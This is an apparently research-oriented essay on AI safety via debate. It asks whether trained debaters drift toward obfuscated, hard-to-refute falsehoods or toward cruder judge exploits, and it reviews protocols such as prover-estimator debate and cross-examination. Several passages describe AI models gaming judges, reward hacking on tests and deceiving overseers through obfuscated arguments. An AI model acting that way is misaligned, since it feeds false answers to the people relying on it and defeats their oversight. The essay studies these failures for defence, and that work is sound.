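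A model that starts out honest will produce few obfuscated arguments for training to reward. But if it produces one in every ten thousand debates, a run of a million debates will still contain about a hundred. If those arguments win more often than the model's other arguments, starting from an honest model will delay the shift toward obfuscation but not prevent it.

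## The case that training finds cheaper judge exploits first

Even if obfuscated arguments would win debates, training may teach a debater cruder ways to fool its judge long before it learns to produce arguments that nobody can refute. A debater can write in capitals or accuse its opponent of a catastrophic error whatever the question is. An obfuscated argument takes more work because its claims have to suit the particular subject.

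Barnes and Christiano remarked in 2020 that a dishonest debater in a free-text debate may have little need for obfuscation, because it can already make ambiguous statements, draw attention away from the weak parts of its case, or deliberately misread its opponent. The tactic that training reinforces first depends on how often the model tries each one and how much reward each one earns.

### A worked example

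Suppose, for illustration, that a debater's ordinary arguments earn an average reward of 0.5. Once in a hundred tries, it uses a judge exploit that earns 0.8, a gain of 0.3. Once in a million tries, it produces an obfuscated argument that earns 1.0, a gain of 0.5.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives the expected update for a model that has two kinds of output. Training adjusts a number called a logit, which rises as one kind becomes more likely, and on average

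change in logit ∝ p(1 − p) × g

where p is the probability of that kind of output and g is how much more reward it earns than the other kind. When p is small, 1 − p is close to 1, so the push is roughly the probability times the gain. That comes to 0.003 for the exploit and 0.0000005 for the obfuscated argument. The exploit gets 6,000 times the push, although the obfuscated argument earns more whenever it occurs.

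In practice the difference is larger, because training works from samples. In 10,000 debates, the exploit will appear about a hundred times, while there is a 99% chance that no obfuscated argument will appear at all. Standard methods weight each sampled output by its gain alone, however unlikely it was (Osband, 2026, *Delightful Policy Gradient*), so an obfuscated argument that does appear is not penalized for being rare. Its only disadvantage is that the model seldom produces it.

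Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested this kind of reasoning in training without an opponent. They trained a small language model on maths problems, with another model as the only judge. Such judges sometimes accept worthless answers, such as a single opening brace or the words "Thought process:". The researchers measured how often the model used each of fourteen such tricks before training, and how often the judge accepted each one. At least one trick took hold in 12 of the main runs, and in all 12 the first to take hold was the one with the highest product of these two rates. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified the first trick in six of those 12 runs, and the model's rate of use alone identified it in two.

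Lyu and colleagues had to plant the tricks in the model's earlier training data to see this. In one run without planted tricks, the model used them only five times in 76,800 responses, and none took hold. An argument that the model produces once in a million tries would have about a 7% chance of appearing in a run of that length. One appearance would probably not be enough for it to take hold, since every trick that did so in the main runs had first been rewarded at least 234 times. These results come from one model of 1.5 billion parameters and some very short strings, so they support the arithmetic but provide little evidence about how common obfuscated arguments are.

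The arithmetic predicts which trick comes first better than it predicts when. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, collected 325 training runs on coding problems with known loopholes. Models that cheated more at the start sometimes took longer to start cheating on half their attempts. The timing also depended on the order of the problems and the size of the updates, and cheating took hold sooner when more attempts were sampled per problem. Sampling more attempts should make obfuscation appear sooner too.

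### Why exploits would be cheaper

The example assumes that judge exploits are much more common than obfuscated arguments. One reason to believe this is that a single exploit can work on every question, so every debate is a chance to reward it. An obfuscated argument about icebergs is no use in a debate about trains, unless the model has learned a general method for making such arguments. *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), by the research group Arcadia Alignment, suggests that reinforcement learning may select for universal judge-hacking behaviours. Best-of-N, where researchers sample N outputs and keep the one the judge scores highest, can't show this because it treats each question separately.

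Making an exploit slightly harder to find can greatly reduce how often models use it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports a test in which AI agents played a word game while a file containing the solution was stored somewhere on the computer. Cheating fell steadily as the file became harder to find. Two of the five models cheated every time at the easiest level and never at a harder one. These agents weren't being trained, but training can only reward cheating that the model attempts.

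The difficulty of solving a task honestly also matters. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) argues that cheating emerges when it is simpler than solving the task. When the tasks became harder and the loopholes stayed the same, every model cheated more. Two Claude models that had never cheated on the standard tasks cheated on 1.8% and 1.2% of the hard ones. Lyu and colleagues found that the tricks they studied took hold only on hard problems, where few answers earn any reward and each rewarded answer is therefore reinforced more strongly. This is discouraging because debate is meant to supervise answers to hard questions.

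But the same argument implies that debaters will be honest where honesty is the easier way to win. Kenton and colleagues instructed a proposer to give wrong answers to maths problems, but training led it to solve them correctly. They suspect that solving them was the easier way to win.

### After an exploit is closed

A developer might notice the capitals and the talk of catastrophic errors, and change the rules or improve the judge so that these tactics stop working. Training might then favour honest play again, another exploit, or obfuscation.

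Training should return to honest play if nothing else that the model produces reasonably often does better. One of Lyu and colleagues' judges accepted each of the fourteen strings on at most 0.4% of problems, and no trick took hold against it. With judges that accepted the strings more often, blocking a single trick achieved little. In two repeat runs, the researchers blocked the trick that the judge accepted most often, and the trick that had taken hold in the original run did so again. In two others, they blocked the trick that had taken hold originally, and a different one took hold 10 steps later than the original had in one run and 20 steps later in the other, out of 300. With fourteen planted tricks, another was always available, so a judge with fewer weaknesses might take longer to exploit.

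A blocked exploit can also come back in a new form. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) describes simulations in which a model looks for loopholes in rules, such as those for drug patents and credit cards, and new rules close the loopholes it has used. Over 100 rounds, the exploits became more subtle. In the patent and credit card simulations, the model kept the same basic exploit and adapted it to the wording of the new rules. Many of those rules addressed the exploit's visible form but not its mechanism.

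In Kenton and colleagues' debate training, the critic won by sheer length until a word limit prevented this. It then turned partly to pointing out real gaps in the proposer's reasoning and partly to nitpicking.

The human debates of 2019 and 2020 are the clearest case of obfuscation coming last. Barnes and Christiano had to write rules against evasion, ambiguity and other tactics. A dishonest debater could give a false impression using only true claims, so the rules let the opponent dispute whether the claims supported the answer. The debater could also keep returning to the same question so that the debate never reached anything the judge could settle, which is why debaters lost points for choosing the next claim. After these rules, only obfuscated arguments remained. But people can see that an old tactic has stopped working and think up a new one, whereas a model has to find one by chance.

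An exploit that is easy to find may later be replaced by another, even if nobody blocks it. In several of Lyu and colleagues' runs, a second trick overtook the first, and in each case the judge accepted the second more often. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) gives a general explanation. Training first strengthens outputs that are already common and well rewarded, and once those have settled, rarer outputs with higher rewards can gain on them.

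In the worked example, however, the wait gets longer. When nearly every debate uses the exploit, the average reward is close to 0.8, and the obfuscated argument's advantage has shrunk from 0.5 to 0.2. The obfuscated argument has probably become rarer too, because the exploit has replaced other arguments. Lyu and colleagues saw this in one run, where the model kept using an inferior trick after one that the judge accepted more often had disappeared from its outputs.

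### Whether obfuscation has intermediate steps

If obfuscated arguments earned extra reward only when finished, the model would have to produce one by chance before training could reinforce it. But if rough versions also won slightly more often, training could gradually improve them, and the once-in-a-million figure would matter much less.

Barnes and Christiano's recipe in formal logic suggests that such a slope could exist. Suppose the critic can only guess which part is false, and the judge rules correctly on whichever part the critic challenges. The proposer then wins 50% of debates with one layer of splitting, 75% with two and 87.5% with three.

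But training reinforces an argument only if it wins more often than the model's average. Suppose honest answers win 70% of debates. Against a critic who guesses, training will discourage the one-layer version, and the model would have to try two layers to beat that rate. Against a critic who picks the false branch 90% of the time, the proposer wins 10% of debates with one layer and 19% with two, and needs twelve layers to do better than honesty. Each added layer still raises the win rate, but training would not reward versions with fewer than twelve. On questions so hard that honest answers win only 40% of debates, a single layer is enough to do better than honesty against a critic who guesses. A skilled critic and winnable honest arguments therefore protect against the early steps toward obfuscation as well as the finished strategy.

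Training could also push a proposer toward longer arguments, where a flaw might be harder to spot, but length alone may not help the proposer much. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) tested how well models check logical proofs for errors, and found that length did little to hurt the twelve best models on proofs of up to a few hundred steps. Strict rules settle whether each step in such a proof is right, whereas a critic may be unsure about many steps of an English argument, and those doubts could add up as the argument grows.

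A proposer might also win slightly more often as its claims become vaguer, because the critic has nothing definite to attack. But a competent critic can point out that a claim is vague. If the judge ignores that objection, the proposer has found another judge exploit, and further training toward vagueness will improve the exploit without producing obfuscation.

Even so, exploits of this sort could make obfuscated arguments more common. A proposer rewarded for long arguments with many parts will write more of them, and some will contain a flaw that nobody can find. Such an argument might go from appearing in one debate in a million to one in a thousand. Rewarding honest arguments that are long and detailed could have the same effect. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave judges an artificial bias,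 such as a preference for certain words or for self-praise, and recorded when the model in training began to exploit it. This happened as early as step 68 when the favoured feature was about as common in good answers as in bad ones, and as late as step 478 when it mostly accompanied bad ones. Detailed, many-step arguments probably often accompany good answers to hard questions, so training may encourage them early.

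Wang and colleagues also found that a trick spreads more slowly when the model has trouble performing it. Their model could produce one favoured format only 66% of the time when told to, and that format was the only exploit whose use didn't surge after the model discovered it in training. Choosing a whole series of claims that a critic can't assess is presumably much harder than following a format.

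### Reassuring and alarming readings

This argument is somewhat reassuring for people who expected trained debaters to obfuscate. Anyone reading the transcripts can see capital letters and invented catastrophes, and can try to fix the problem. Christiano and colleagues feared that clear warnings might come very late, but if crude failures come first, developers get a warning while their models are still weak. They could also keep testing simple debate protocols without first solving the obfuscated arguments problem.

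A judge swayed by bold type is still wrong, and the false answer does as much damage as one that won because no one could find the flaw in its argument. Arcadia Alignment is concerned that, on questions that are hard to verify, models will become more compelling faster than they become more accurate. Even without obfuscation, this could undermine the safety research that people hope to give them.

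Fixing the easier exploits also removes the alternatives that kept obfuscated arguments rare. The developer will mostly fix exploits that are easy to see, so the remaining ones will tend to be harder to notice. When nobody knows the answer to a question, the developer would have trouble telling whether a transcript without all-caps text or bluster came from an honest debater or from one using a less obvious exploit.

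## How much computation a hard-to-refute falsehood takes

How likely a model is to find an obfuscated argument by chance depends partly on how much work it takes to make one. Barnes and Christiano's recipe suggests that it takes very little, as long as the proposer can find enough statements that the critic can't judge. Complexity theorists have since looked for debate rules under which such arguments no longer help the debaters who make them.

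### The recipe, split by split

In Barnes and Christiano's recipe, the proposer defends an answer with a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about even odds of being true if the answer is wrong. The proposer argues that the subclaim is true and that the answer follows from it, then uses the same method to defend whichever part the critic challenges.

In formal logic, one uncertain statement is enough to make a subclaim of this sort. Let A be the answer and B a statement equally likely to be true or false. The subclaim is "if B, then A".

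| A | B | "If B, then A" | "If that subclaim holds, then A" |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true or false | true | true |
| false | true | false | true |
| false | false | true | false |

If A is false, exactly one of the two parts is false, and which one depends on whether B is true. The proposer doesn't have to work that out. If it easily could, a critic of similar ability probably could too, and would know which part to attack. In the argument about RSA-2048, B is the statement that the number's smaller prime factor is below X.

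The proposer only has to split the parts of the argument that the critic challenges. An argument that splits in two at each of ten levels has 1,023 splits when written out in full, and ends in 1,024 small claims, the leaves of the tree. In a debate, the proposer makes ten of those splits. Each further level doubles the size of the full argument but adds only one split to the proposer's work.

Logic allows B to be about anything, such as whether the number of passengers on a certain train is even. But nobody would accept "if the number of passengers is even, the water level falls" in an English argument about icebergs, so the recipe also requires subclaims that are substantial and sound honest. Meeting these two requirements is probably most of the difficulty, and the recipe doesn't explain how to do it.

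### Hard problems without known solutions

A problem can be hard in the worst case, meaning that every fast method fails on some instances, and still be easy on almost every instance that comes up. In *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, Impagliazzo (1995) described several possible worlds that nobody had ruled out. They differ in how easily someone can produce hard instances of problems whose solutions are easy to check. He illustrated them with Professor Grouse, who wants to humiliate his pupil Gauss by setting a problem that Gauss can't solve and then showing the class the answer.

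In the world Impagliazzo calls Heuristica, hard instances exist but are hard to find. Grouse, a teacher, might need a week to find a problem that his student Gauss couldn't solve in a day, and a year to find one that Gauss couldn't solve in a month. In Pessiland, Grouse can easily produce problems that Gauss can't solve, but he can't produce their solutions, so he can't show the class an answer.

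A dishonest proposer could do well in Pessiland, because it needs problems that are hard on average but doesn't need to know their solutions. It wins if the critic fails to find the flaw, and it never has to reveal where the flaw was. It would do much worse in Heuristica, where the computation needed to find hard subclaims would grow with the computation the critic needs to resolve them.

Encryption relies on one-way functions, which do not exist in Pessiland. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse on typical outputs. Someone can choose a secret input and publish the output, creating a hard problem together with its solution. As the survey *Average-Case Complexity* explains, if one-way functions exist, some problems are hard on randomly chosen inputs. So if modern encryption is secure, producing hard problems takes little computation. The survey calls it a long-standing open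 question whether P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems with easily checked solutions cannot be solved quickly, would imply that one-way functions exist.

One proposed defence for the critic requires problems whose solutions it already knows. In *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, the critic makes up a problem similar to the proposer's, keeps the solution secret, and gives the problem to a fresh copy of the proposer. In the RSA case, the critic multiplies two primes and asks about the factors of the product. If the copy confidently but wrongly says that a range contains no factor, the critic can reveal the factor in that range.

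This defence wouldn't work in Pessiland, and it doesn't always work with one-way functions either. One example in the post is a proof-of-work puzzle, in which a solver looks for an input that makes a scrambling function produce a prescribed output. A critic who may choose the output can pick an input first and compute the output from it, but if the output is fixed, the critic has to solve the puzzle. A reader also pointed out that the copy could answer "I don't know". According to the reply, nobody knew how to define similar problems so that this answer would count against the proposer.

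These results show that generating hard problems may take little computation, but they don't show that a proposer can combine such problems into a plausible case for any false answer it chooses. They also concern precisely defined problems, and it is unclear how well they apply to claims about history or the effects of a drug.

### What the critic's intuition is worth

Suppose a ten-level argument has one flaw among its 1,024 leaves, and the critic chooses which half to challenge at each split. The critic's chance of reaching the flaw is its accuracy at a single split raised to the tenth power. The table also gives the number of levels the proposer would need to bring that chance below one in a thousand.

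| Critic's accuracy at each split | Chance of reaching the flaw in ten levels | Debates per success | Levels needed for less than 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 0.1% | 1,024 | 10 |
| 60% | 0.6% | 165 | 14 |
| 70% | 2.8% | 35 | 20 |
| 80% | 11% | 9 | 31 |
| 90% | 35% | 3 | 66 |

The outcome depends heavily on how accurate the critic's intuition is. Raising its accuracy at each split from 60% to 70% makes it almost five times as likely to find the flaw. But the critic needs good intuition throughout the argument. If it is 90% accurate at five splits and guesses at the other five, it finds the flaw in about one debate in 54. A proposer can therefore make several transparent splits, as long as enough of the others are opaque.

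These numbers also affect what the critic can learn. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a critic choosing at random among q subclaims at each of d levels will catch a flaw only once in qᵈ debates. Training can't reinforce successes that almost never occur. A critic that chooses correctly 60% of the time at each of ten levels would succeed in about six of every thousand debates, which is often enough for training to reinforce, and even a modest improvement in its accuracy would bring many more successes.

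A critic could also ignore its intuition and check all the leaves. A current language model could probably check 1,024 leaves. A tree with thirty levels has more than a billion, although the proposer still makes only thirty splits. Barnes and Christiano conclude that the judge can trust an argument if it is small enough for a random search to find a single flaw, or robust enough that only many flaws could overturn it. They suspect that such arguments may have to be small compared with the computation used in training.

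A reply under *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests giving each side extra resources in turn and seeing whether the verdict changes. The suggestion is for problems where, unlike in factoring, extra effort brings gradual progress.

### Writing out the whole argument

Obfuscation does not help the proposer under the 2023 protocol in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, because the proposer has to write out the whole argument at the start, in steps that a person could judge. The critic can therefore go through the argument step by step, predicting how a person would judge each one. It then names one step that it believes is wrong, and the judge rules on that step alone.

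The protocol is doubly efficient because the honest debater needs only slightly more computing than it takes to solve the problem, and the number of human judgments stays constant as the argument grows. If people's judgments vary, the proposer gives a probability for each one, and the critic can challenge a probability that looks wrong. The honest side wins even if its opponent has unlimited computing power, because more computing can't make a false step true.

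The computation required depends on the length of the argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a model that has learned a shortcut during training. The model might answer a question in a few steps, while a justification that people can follow could be as long as the entire training dataset, which is too long for the proposer to write out even if the answer were true.

### Making the proposer point to the error

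Brown-Cohen and colleagues' prover-estimator debate keeps the summaries but makes the critic's task easier. They designed it because, in earlier protocols of this kind, the dishonest debater has a strategy they call "computationally efficient", while the honest debater must solve an intractable problem to win. A strategy is efficient if debaters of the assumed size and power can carry it out. The proposer in the RSA example, for instance, does little more than divide a range of numbers into intervals. This definition does not cover how easily training would find the strategy.

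In the new protocol, the critic is the estimator. It says how likely claims are to be true and doesn't have to find the false one. After the proposer gives its answer and the critic gives a probability for it, each round goes as follows:

1. The proposer says whether the critic's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few subclaims.
2. The critic gives probabilities for the subclaims and for their combinations.
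3. The proposer gains if the new probabilities imply that the old one was wrong in the direction it named, and loses if they imply the opposite.
4. The proposer chooses the subclaim to discuss next.

In the last round, the judge's verdict on the remaining claim replaces the critic's probabilities. The critic loses whatever the proposer gains.

In the earlier argument with one flaw among 1,024 leaves, the critic knows that the conclusion is false but not where the error is. It gives the conclusion a 0% probability of being true and each of the two subclaims 50%, since one of them is false and it can't tell which. Whichever subclaim the proposer chooses, the next one down gets 75%, and the leaf at the end gets 1,023/1,024.

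If the proposer says that this last estimate is too low, it gains 1/1,024 when the leaf is true and loses 1,023/1,024 when the leaf is false, which happens once in 1,024 debates. Its average gain is zero, and it does no better by saying that the estimate is too high. The critic therefore defeats the argument by being honest about its uncertainty, without finding the flaw.

This works only if the proposer doesn't know where the flaw is either. Suppose there is a single split and the proposer knows that the left half is true. The critic gives the left half a 50% probability, the proposer says this is too low, and the judge confirms that the left half is true. The proposer gains half a point every time while defending a false conclusion.

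A reader raised this case in the discussion under *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025). Irving answered that the protocol assumes both debaters have the same heuristics, the learned rules of thumb they use to judge claims. He thinks the proposer shouldn't be able to hide things from a critic that is a similar model and can see its reasoning or context. If the proposer is much stronger than the critic or very different from it, he expects the proposer to find arguments the critic can't defend against.

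Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every proposer strategy there is a critic that keeps the average reward for false answers close to zero. The critic needs an amount of computation comparable to the proposer's, as long as the proposer uses few subclaims per split. The bound on the critic's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per split. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

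The proof starts with a critic that gives equal probability to every combination of true and false subclaims. Whenever the proposer could tell the critic's probabilities from the truth on average, the procedure adjusts them slightly. Only a limited number of adjustments are possible, so the resulting critic is small. But each adjustment requires the true answers, which would take exponential computation to obtain. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the procedure "cannot be run", so developers would have to train a critic in some other way. Pfau asked in the discussion whether the existence of a small critic is enough for practical purposes.

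### Stability and the 2026 protocol

A dishonest critic can use the same tactic against a true argument. If all 1,024 leaves are true, the critic can insist that one is false and that it doesn't know which. This denies a true conclusion outright, but the critic's estimate for whichever leaf the judge checks is off by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The honest proposer gains about 0.001, compared with an average of zero for a liar. Noticing this difference would take on the order of a thousand debates.

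Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be stable. Suppose each subclaim has at most a small probability ε of being wrong. The argument is ρ-stable if the chance that these errors change its conclusion is at most ρ × ε, so a smaller ρ means a more stable argument. If the conclusion needs all q subclaims to be true, ρ equals q, because small doubts about each subclaim can add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. The paper's original version defined stability incorrectly, which left an error in its main theorem. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version came out in July 2026.

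For example, suppose a claim is true if most of the published studies on a drug support it, and the proposer says that two thirds do. There would be no majority only if the proposer had wrongly counted at least a sixth of all the studies as supportive, which is a quarter of those it cites in support. So ρ = 4, however many studies there are. In software, a proposer could supply many tests, so that the case for the code holds even if there is some doubt about each one. Brown-Cohen and Irving contrast this with a programmer who puts everything into one giant Python function. The function probably has many bugs that neither the programmer nor the reviewer can locate, and the critic can give a low probability that it is correct.

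The protocol remains safe without stability, but it rejects true answers that have no stable argument. Barnes doesn't think the protocol solves the examples from 2020, because she had always seen the difficulty as distinguishing honest arguments from obfuscated ones, not just rejecting both.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, present a simpler protocol. The critic first checks ρ, which measures how easily small errors in the subclaims could overturn the conclusion. If ρ is above an agreed limit, the proposer loses immediately. Otherwise the critic picks a subclaim at random, with odds calculated from the structure of the argument. In the drug example, it picks one of the studies that the proposer claims are supportive. If the proposer is lying about the majority, at least a quarter of these claims are false, so the critic has at least a one in four chance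 of picking a false one.

In a debate with d levels, the critic catches a false answer with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With 99 studies at each of three levels and ρ = 4, that probability is at least 1/64, even though the full tree has 970,299 leaves. If the proposer says that only 50 of the 99 studies are supportive, a single error would overturn the majority. Then ρ is 50, and the critic can win by objecting that the argument is too sensitive to errors.

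The critic in this protocol doesn't need to know which subclaims are true, so it doesn't have to share the proposer's heuristics. Its odds hold even against a proposer that knows where the flaw is. The guarantee also applies to each question separately, whereas the earlier guarantee held on average over many questions. The critic can use the same strategy against every proposer, while in prover-estimator debate the right strategy for the critic depends on what the proposer does.

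But the ten-level argument that splits in two and needs every leaf to be true is no easier to refute than before, because ρ is 2 at each split and the critic still catches the flaw only once in 1,024 debates. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol that can learn about the leaves only by asking for human judgments can do substantially better than their ρᵈ. A critic with useful knowledge of its own could still do better. If it were right 90% of the time at each split, it would find the flaw in about a third of debates.

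### Paying once or paying for every question

How much computation a trained proposer needs for obfuscation depends on when it does the work. A proposer without special skill would have to search for a suitable argument each time it defended a false answer. It could suggest a split, check whether it could tell which half was wrong, and try again if it could. In a world like Heuristica, this search could take as much computation as finding the flaw.

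A general skill for choosing opaque subclaims would take a lot of computation to learn but might take little to use. Suppose searching for an opaque subclaim takes 1,000 units of computation per question, while learning the skill takes ten million units and using it takes one unit per question. Learning the skill would then use less computation overall after about 10,000 questions. A large training run could include many more questions than that, and at deployment only the computation for using the skill would be needed. The human debates of 2019 and 2020 fit this pattern, since Barnes told Filan that people could probably get good at these arguments with practice.

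Self-play could make it easier for a proposer to learn to produce falsehoods that are hard to refute. If the critic is a copy of the proposer, the proposer can use its own uncertainty to predict which questions the critic can't answer. With an unfamiliar critic, the proposer would have to guess which errors the critic would easily spot.

But training reinforces attempts that already earn more reward than the alternatives, not attempts that would only save computation later. It may therefore fail to produce a skill that would take little computation to use, if clumsy early versions of that skill lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that obfuscation emerged naturally in the earlier human experiments, which suggests to them that it is "a likely attractor state in some settings". Since those debaters set out to deceive, this is weak evidence that gradient updates would also lead to obfuscation.

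The critic can also learn a skill once and use it many times. If training raises its accuracy at each split from 60% to 90%, it finds the flaw in about one in three debates instead of one in 165. How much training can raise accuracy depends on the subject. A critic would have to learn to factor very large numbers to refute the RSA argument reliably, but might only need to understand buoyancy better to refute an argument about icebergs.

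### Subjects with few opaque statements

Barnes suggested in 2025 that the recipe may run out of opaque statements where the debaters' knowledge is well structured. A commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explained that the proposer has to spread the possible error over many leaves. This is easy with prime factors, because any range of numbers can be cut in two, but the commenter thought it might often be "knowably hard". They suggested trying to construct an obfuscated argument about primality testing to see what obstacles arise.

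Barnes offered a likely explanation in the discussion under Brown-Cohen and Irving. Debaters who understand primality tests have general mathematical concepts that let them quickly tell whether a proposed step is correct, but they have no comparable way to tell which range contains a factor. Barnes and Christiano similarly wrote in 2020 that obfuscation works if the argument's structure is very different from the model's concepts.

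Well-structured knowledge also makes it harder to keep a lie consistent. For example, if a model that had learned to translate a language without seeing translations lied about what one word means, the false meaning would have to fit every other sentence containing that word. The commenter suspected that such a lie would soon lead to a contradiction.

The protection depends on how rare opaque statements are, meaning statements the critic can only guess about. Suppose one in five relevant statements is opaque. A proposer that picks statements at random has about a one in ten million chance of getting ten opaque ones in a row. If it can recognise opaque statements and discard the rest, it needs only about fifty attempts to collect ten. If one in ten thousand is opaque, it needs about 100,000 attempts for each false answer, unless it has learned where to find them.

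Some of what a model has learned may have very little structure that a critic could use. Barnes gave Filan the example of a rule of thumb that a model relies on because it worked throughout training. To defend the rule in a debate, the proposer could state how well it worked on each half of the training data and let the critic challenge either figure. If the proposer exaggerates the rule's overall success, at least one figure must be wrong. But an efficient model won't have kept a record of every example, so even an expert critic may have to guess which half to challenge.

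## Whether honest answers are easier to sustain

A debater that gives a false answer has to defend it against follow-up questions. An honest debater can answer each new question from what it believes about the subject, and if those beliefs are true, its answers will agree with one another. A dishonest debater has to check each new answer against everything it has already claimed. Ten claims make 45 pairs, and a contradiction in any of them could lose the debate. If debaters earn reward only when they hold up under such questions, training might push them towards honesty even though the reward is for winning.

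An honest debater might also have less to learn. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, cites several studies that found patterns inside language models correlating with whether a statement is true. An honest debater could reuse what the model already represents. A dishonest one needs much of the same knowledge to avoid obvious mistakes, and also has to invent something to replace the truth.

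Both arguments work best against a liar who makes up a story, and less well against a proposer that splits a false answer into claims nobody can check.

### Questioning a copy of the debater

The OpenAI team's cross-examination rule was meant to catch debaters who change their story, and it grew out of debates about an iceberg with an air bubble inside, floating in a tub. Suppose a dishonest debater wants to show that water will spill over the edge when the air escapes. It argues:

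1. The iceberg's displacement increases.
2. If the iceberg's displacement increases, water spills over.

Displacement here means the volume below the waterline. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, the first claim is true because the ice sinks lower once the air is gone, but the second is false because the extra ice under water only replaces the lost air. If "the iceberg" includes the air bubble, the first claim is false and the second is true. The debater can wait to see which claim its opponent attacks, then pick the meaning that makes that claim true. A judge who sees only the disputed claim may not notice the switch.

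Barnes told Filan that she first thought of making debaters write down in advance every claim they might need. This was hopeless because a debate can go in too many directions. In cross-examination, the opponent instead questions a copy of the debater saved just after it made the two claims, asking whether "the iceberg" includes the air. The copy has no information about which claim is under attack, so it can't pick the convenient meaning. If it always gives the same meaning, the opponent attacks whichever claim is false under that meaning. If it answers at random, the opponent asks several times and shows the judge the contradiction. If both answers are equally likely, asking five times will produce both of them 94% of the time.

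An honest debater is less likely to contradict itself under questioning, but it still can. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked four language models for their views on 300 moral dilemmas and other matters of opinion. The models nearly always gave the same answer when a question was repeated in the same words. But rewording changed at least one model's answer so often that the researchers dropped 155 of the 300 questions. Models may be more consistent about facts than about opinions, but an opponent who chooses how to word its questions could still lead an honest debater to contradict itself and appear dishonest.

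The OpenAI team also worried about the early stages of training, when both debaters might be partly dishonest. They had told judges to assume that at least one debater was completely honest. A judge who follows this rule may favour complete honesty over lying but not reliably favour a small lie over a big one, so training would have no gradual path towards honesty. One reader replied that the debater who lies more blatantly will usually get caught first, and that this might be enough to provide such a path.

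Cross-examination does little against obfuscation. In the argument about RSA-2048, the proposer claims there is no factor below X and no factor above X. Both claims have a definite meaning, and every copy of the proposer can consistently defend both. One of them is false, but the proposer doesn't know which, so its copies can't reveal the flaw.

A copy might admit that it is only 50% sure of each claim, which would hurt the proposer. But the proposer can avoid this by learning to say it is confident in whatever it has claimed, which is a lie that is easy to keep consistent.

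### How much harder lying has to be

In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, the researcher Abram Demski tries to work out how large an advantage honesty needs. He proposes a game in which the judge scores each statement as it comes. If a debater's objection seems to defeat the opponent's last statement, the debater earns 1 point and the opponent loses 2. A debater who concedes neither gains nor loses points.

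In Demski's example, someone asks what to do with a $100 note. The first AI suggests a kitten. The second objects that the person might have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, so it gains 1 point and the first loses 2. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten, so it gains 1 point and the second loses 2. The second then concedes. Both finish with −1, so the second AI would have done better to keep quiet.

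The penalty for a refuted objection is larger than the reward for making one because a debater might get the last word. Suppose an objection earns 1 point, and there is a 10% chance that the debate ends right after a false one. Otherwise, the opponent refutes it. If the penalty were 1 point, the false objection would gain 0.1 points on average. With a penalty of 2 points, it loses 0.8 on average. The points also add up over the debate, so a debater that has lied once gains nothing by defending the lie. In an ordinary debate with one verdict at the end, it would have to keep defending the lie to have any chance of winning.

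If the opponent has just lied, the honest debater may earn 1 point by pointing this out, but the opponent may then answer with another lie and take away 2. Demski concludes that speaking up raises the honest debater's expected score only if a true refutation is more than twice as likely to convince the judge as a false reply to it. For example, if true refutations work 80% of the time and false replies 30% of the time, speaking up gains 0.8 points and loses 0.6 on average. If false replies work half the time, the average loss rises to 1 point, and the honest debater should stay silent.

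When the opponent has told the truth, the same figures make lying very unattractive. A false objection that works 30% of the time gains 0.3, but the true reply takes away 1.6. So honesty should spread if a convincing lie is more than twice as hard to produce as a true refutation. If the difference in difficulty is smaller, debaters may stop objecting to each other, and a proposer can then open with a lie and expect no challenge.

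Demski admits that some lies are easier than others. For the calculation to support honesty in general, the easiest lie would have to be twice as hard to make convincing as the hardest true refutation. Obfuscated arguments are a likely exception. Demski assumes that every bad argument has an explanation of why it is bad. An obfuscated argument has one, but the critic can't find it. If the critic can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere, and this convinces the judge 5% of the time, the critic no longer benefits from speaking up once false replies work more than 2.5% of the time.

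Honesty may not be the only stable strategy. If both debaters are honest, each expects a lie to be refuted and has no reason to try one. But if every argument, true or false, has some objection that would fool the judge, debaters may do equally well by attacking everything or by conceding early to avoid losing points. Demski compares this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player can gain a little by making the other lose more, and calls finding the honest equilibrium a challenge for training. Even if training found it, honest debaters would concede as soon as they heard a good answer, so they would get little practice at refuting bad ones.

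After a discussion with Shah, Demski added a note that weakens the case further. If a liar can always find another convincing reply, the judge can't tell honest play from dishonest play, whatever the scoring. Shah suggested assuming that a liar sometimes runs out of convincing replies. Demski preferred to assume only that such replies are harder to find during training, which is close to what the calculation was supposed to help decide. Demski also conceded that the essay gave little reason to prefer the unusual scoring.

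### Questions on which the truth wins

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) studies a simpler game in which nobody tells an outright lie. The world is a long list of features, each a number between 0 and 1, and the answer to a question depends on some of them. Both debaters know the whole list. They take turns revealing features to a judge who reasons perfectly but hears only N arguments from each side. The judge could check and punish a false claim about a feature, so debaters can mislead only by choosing what to reveal.

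If the answer depends on at most N features, the honest debater can reveal all of them and the true answer wins, but with N + 1 features the error can be as large as possible.

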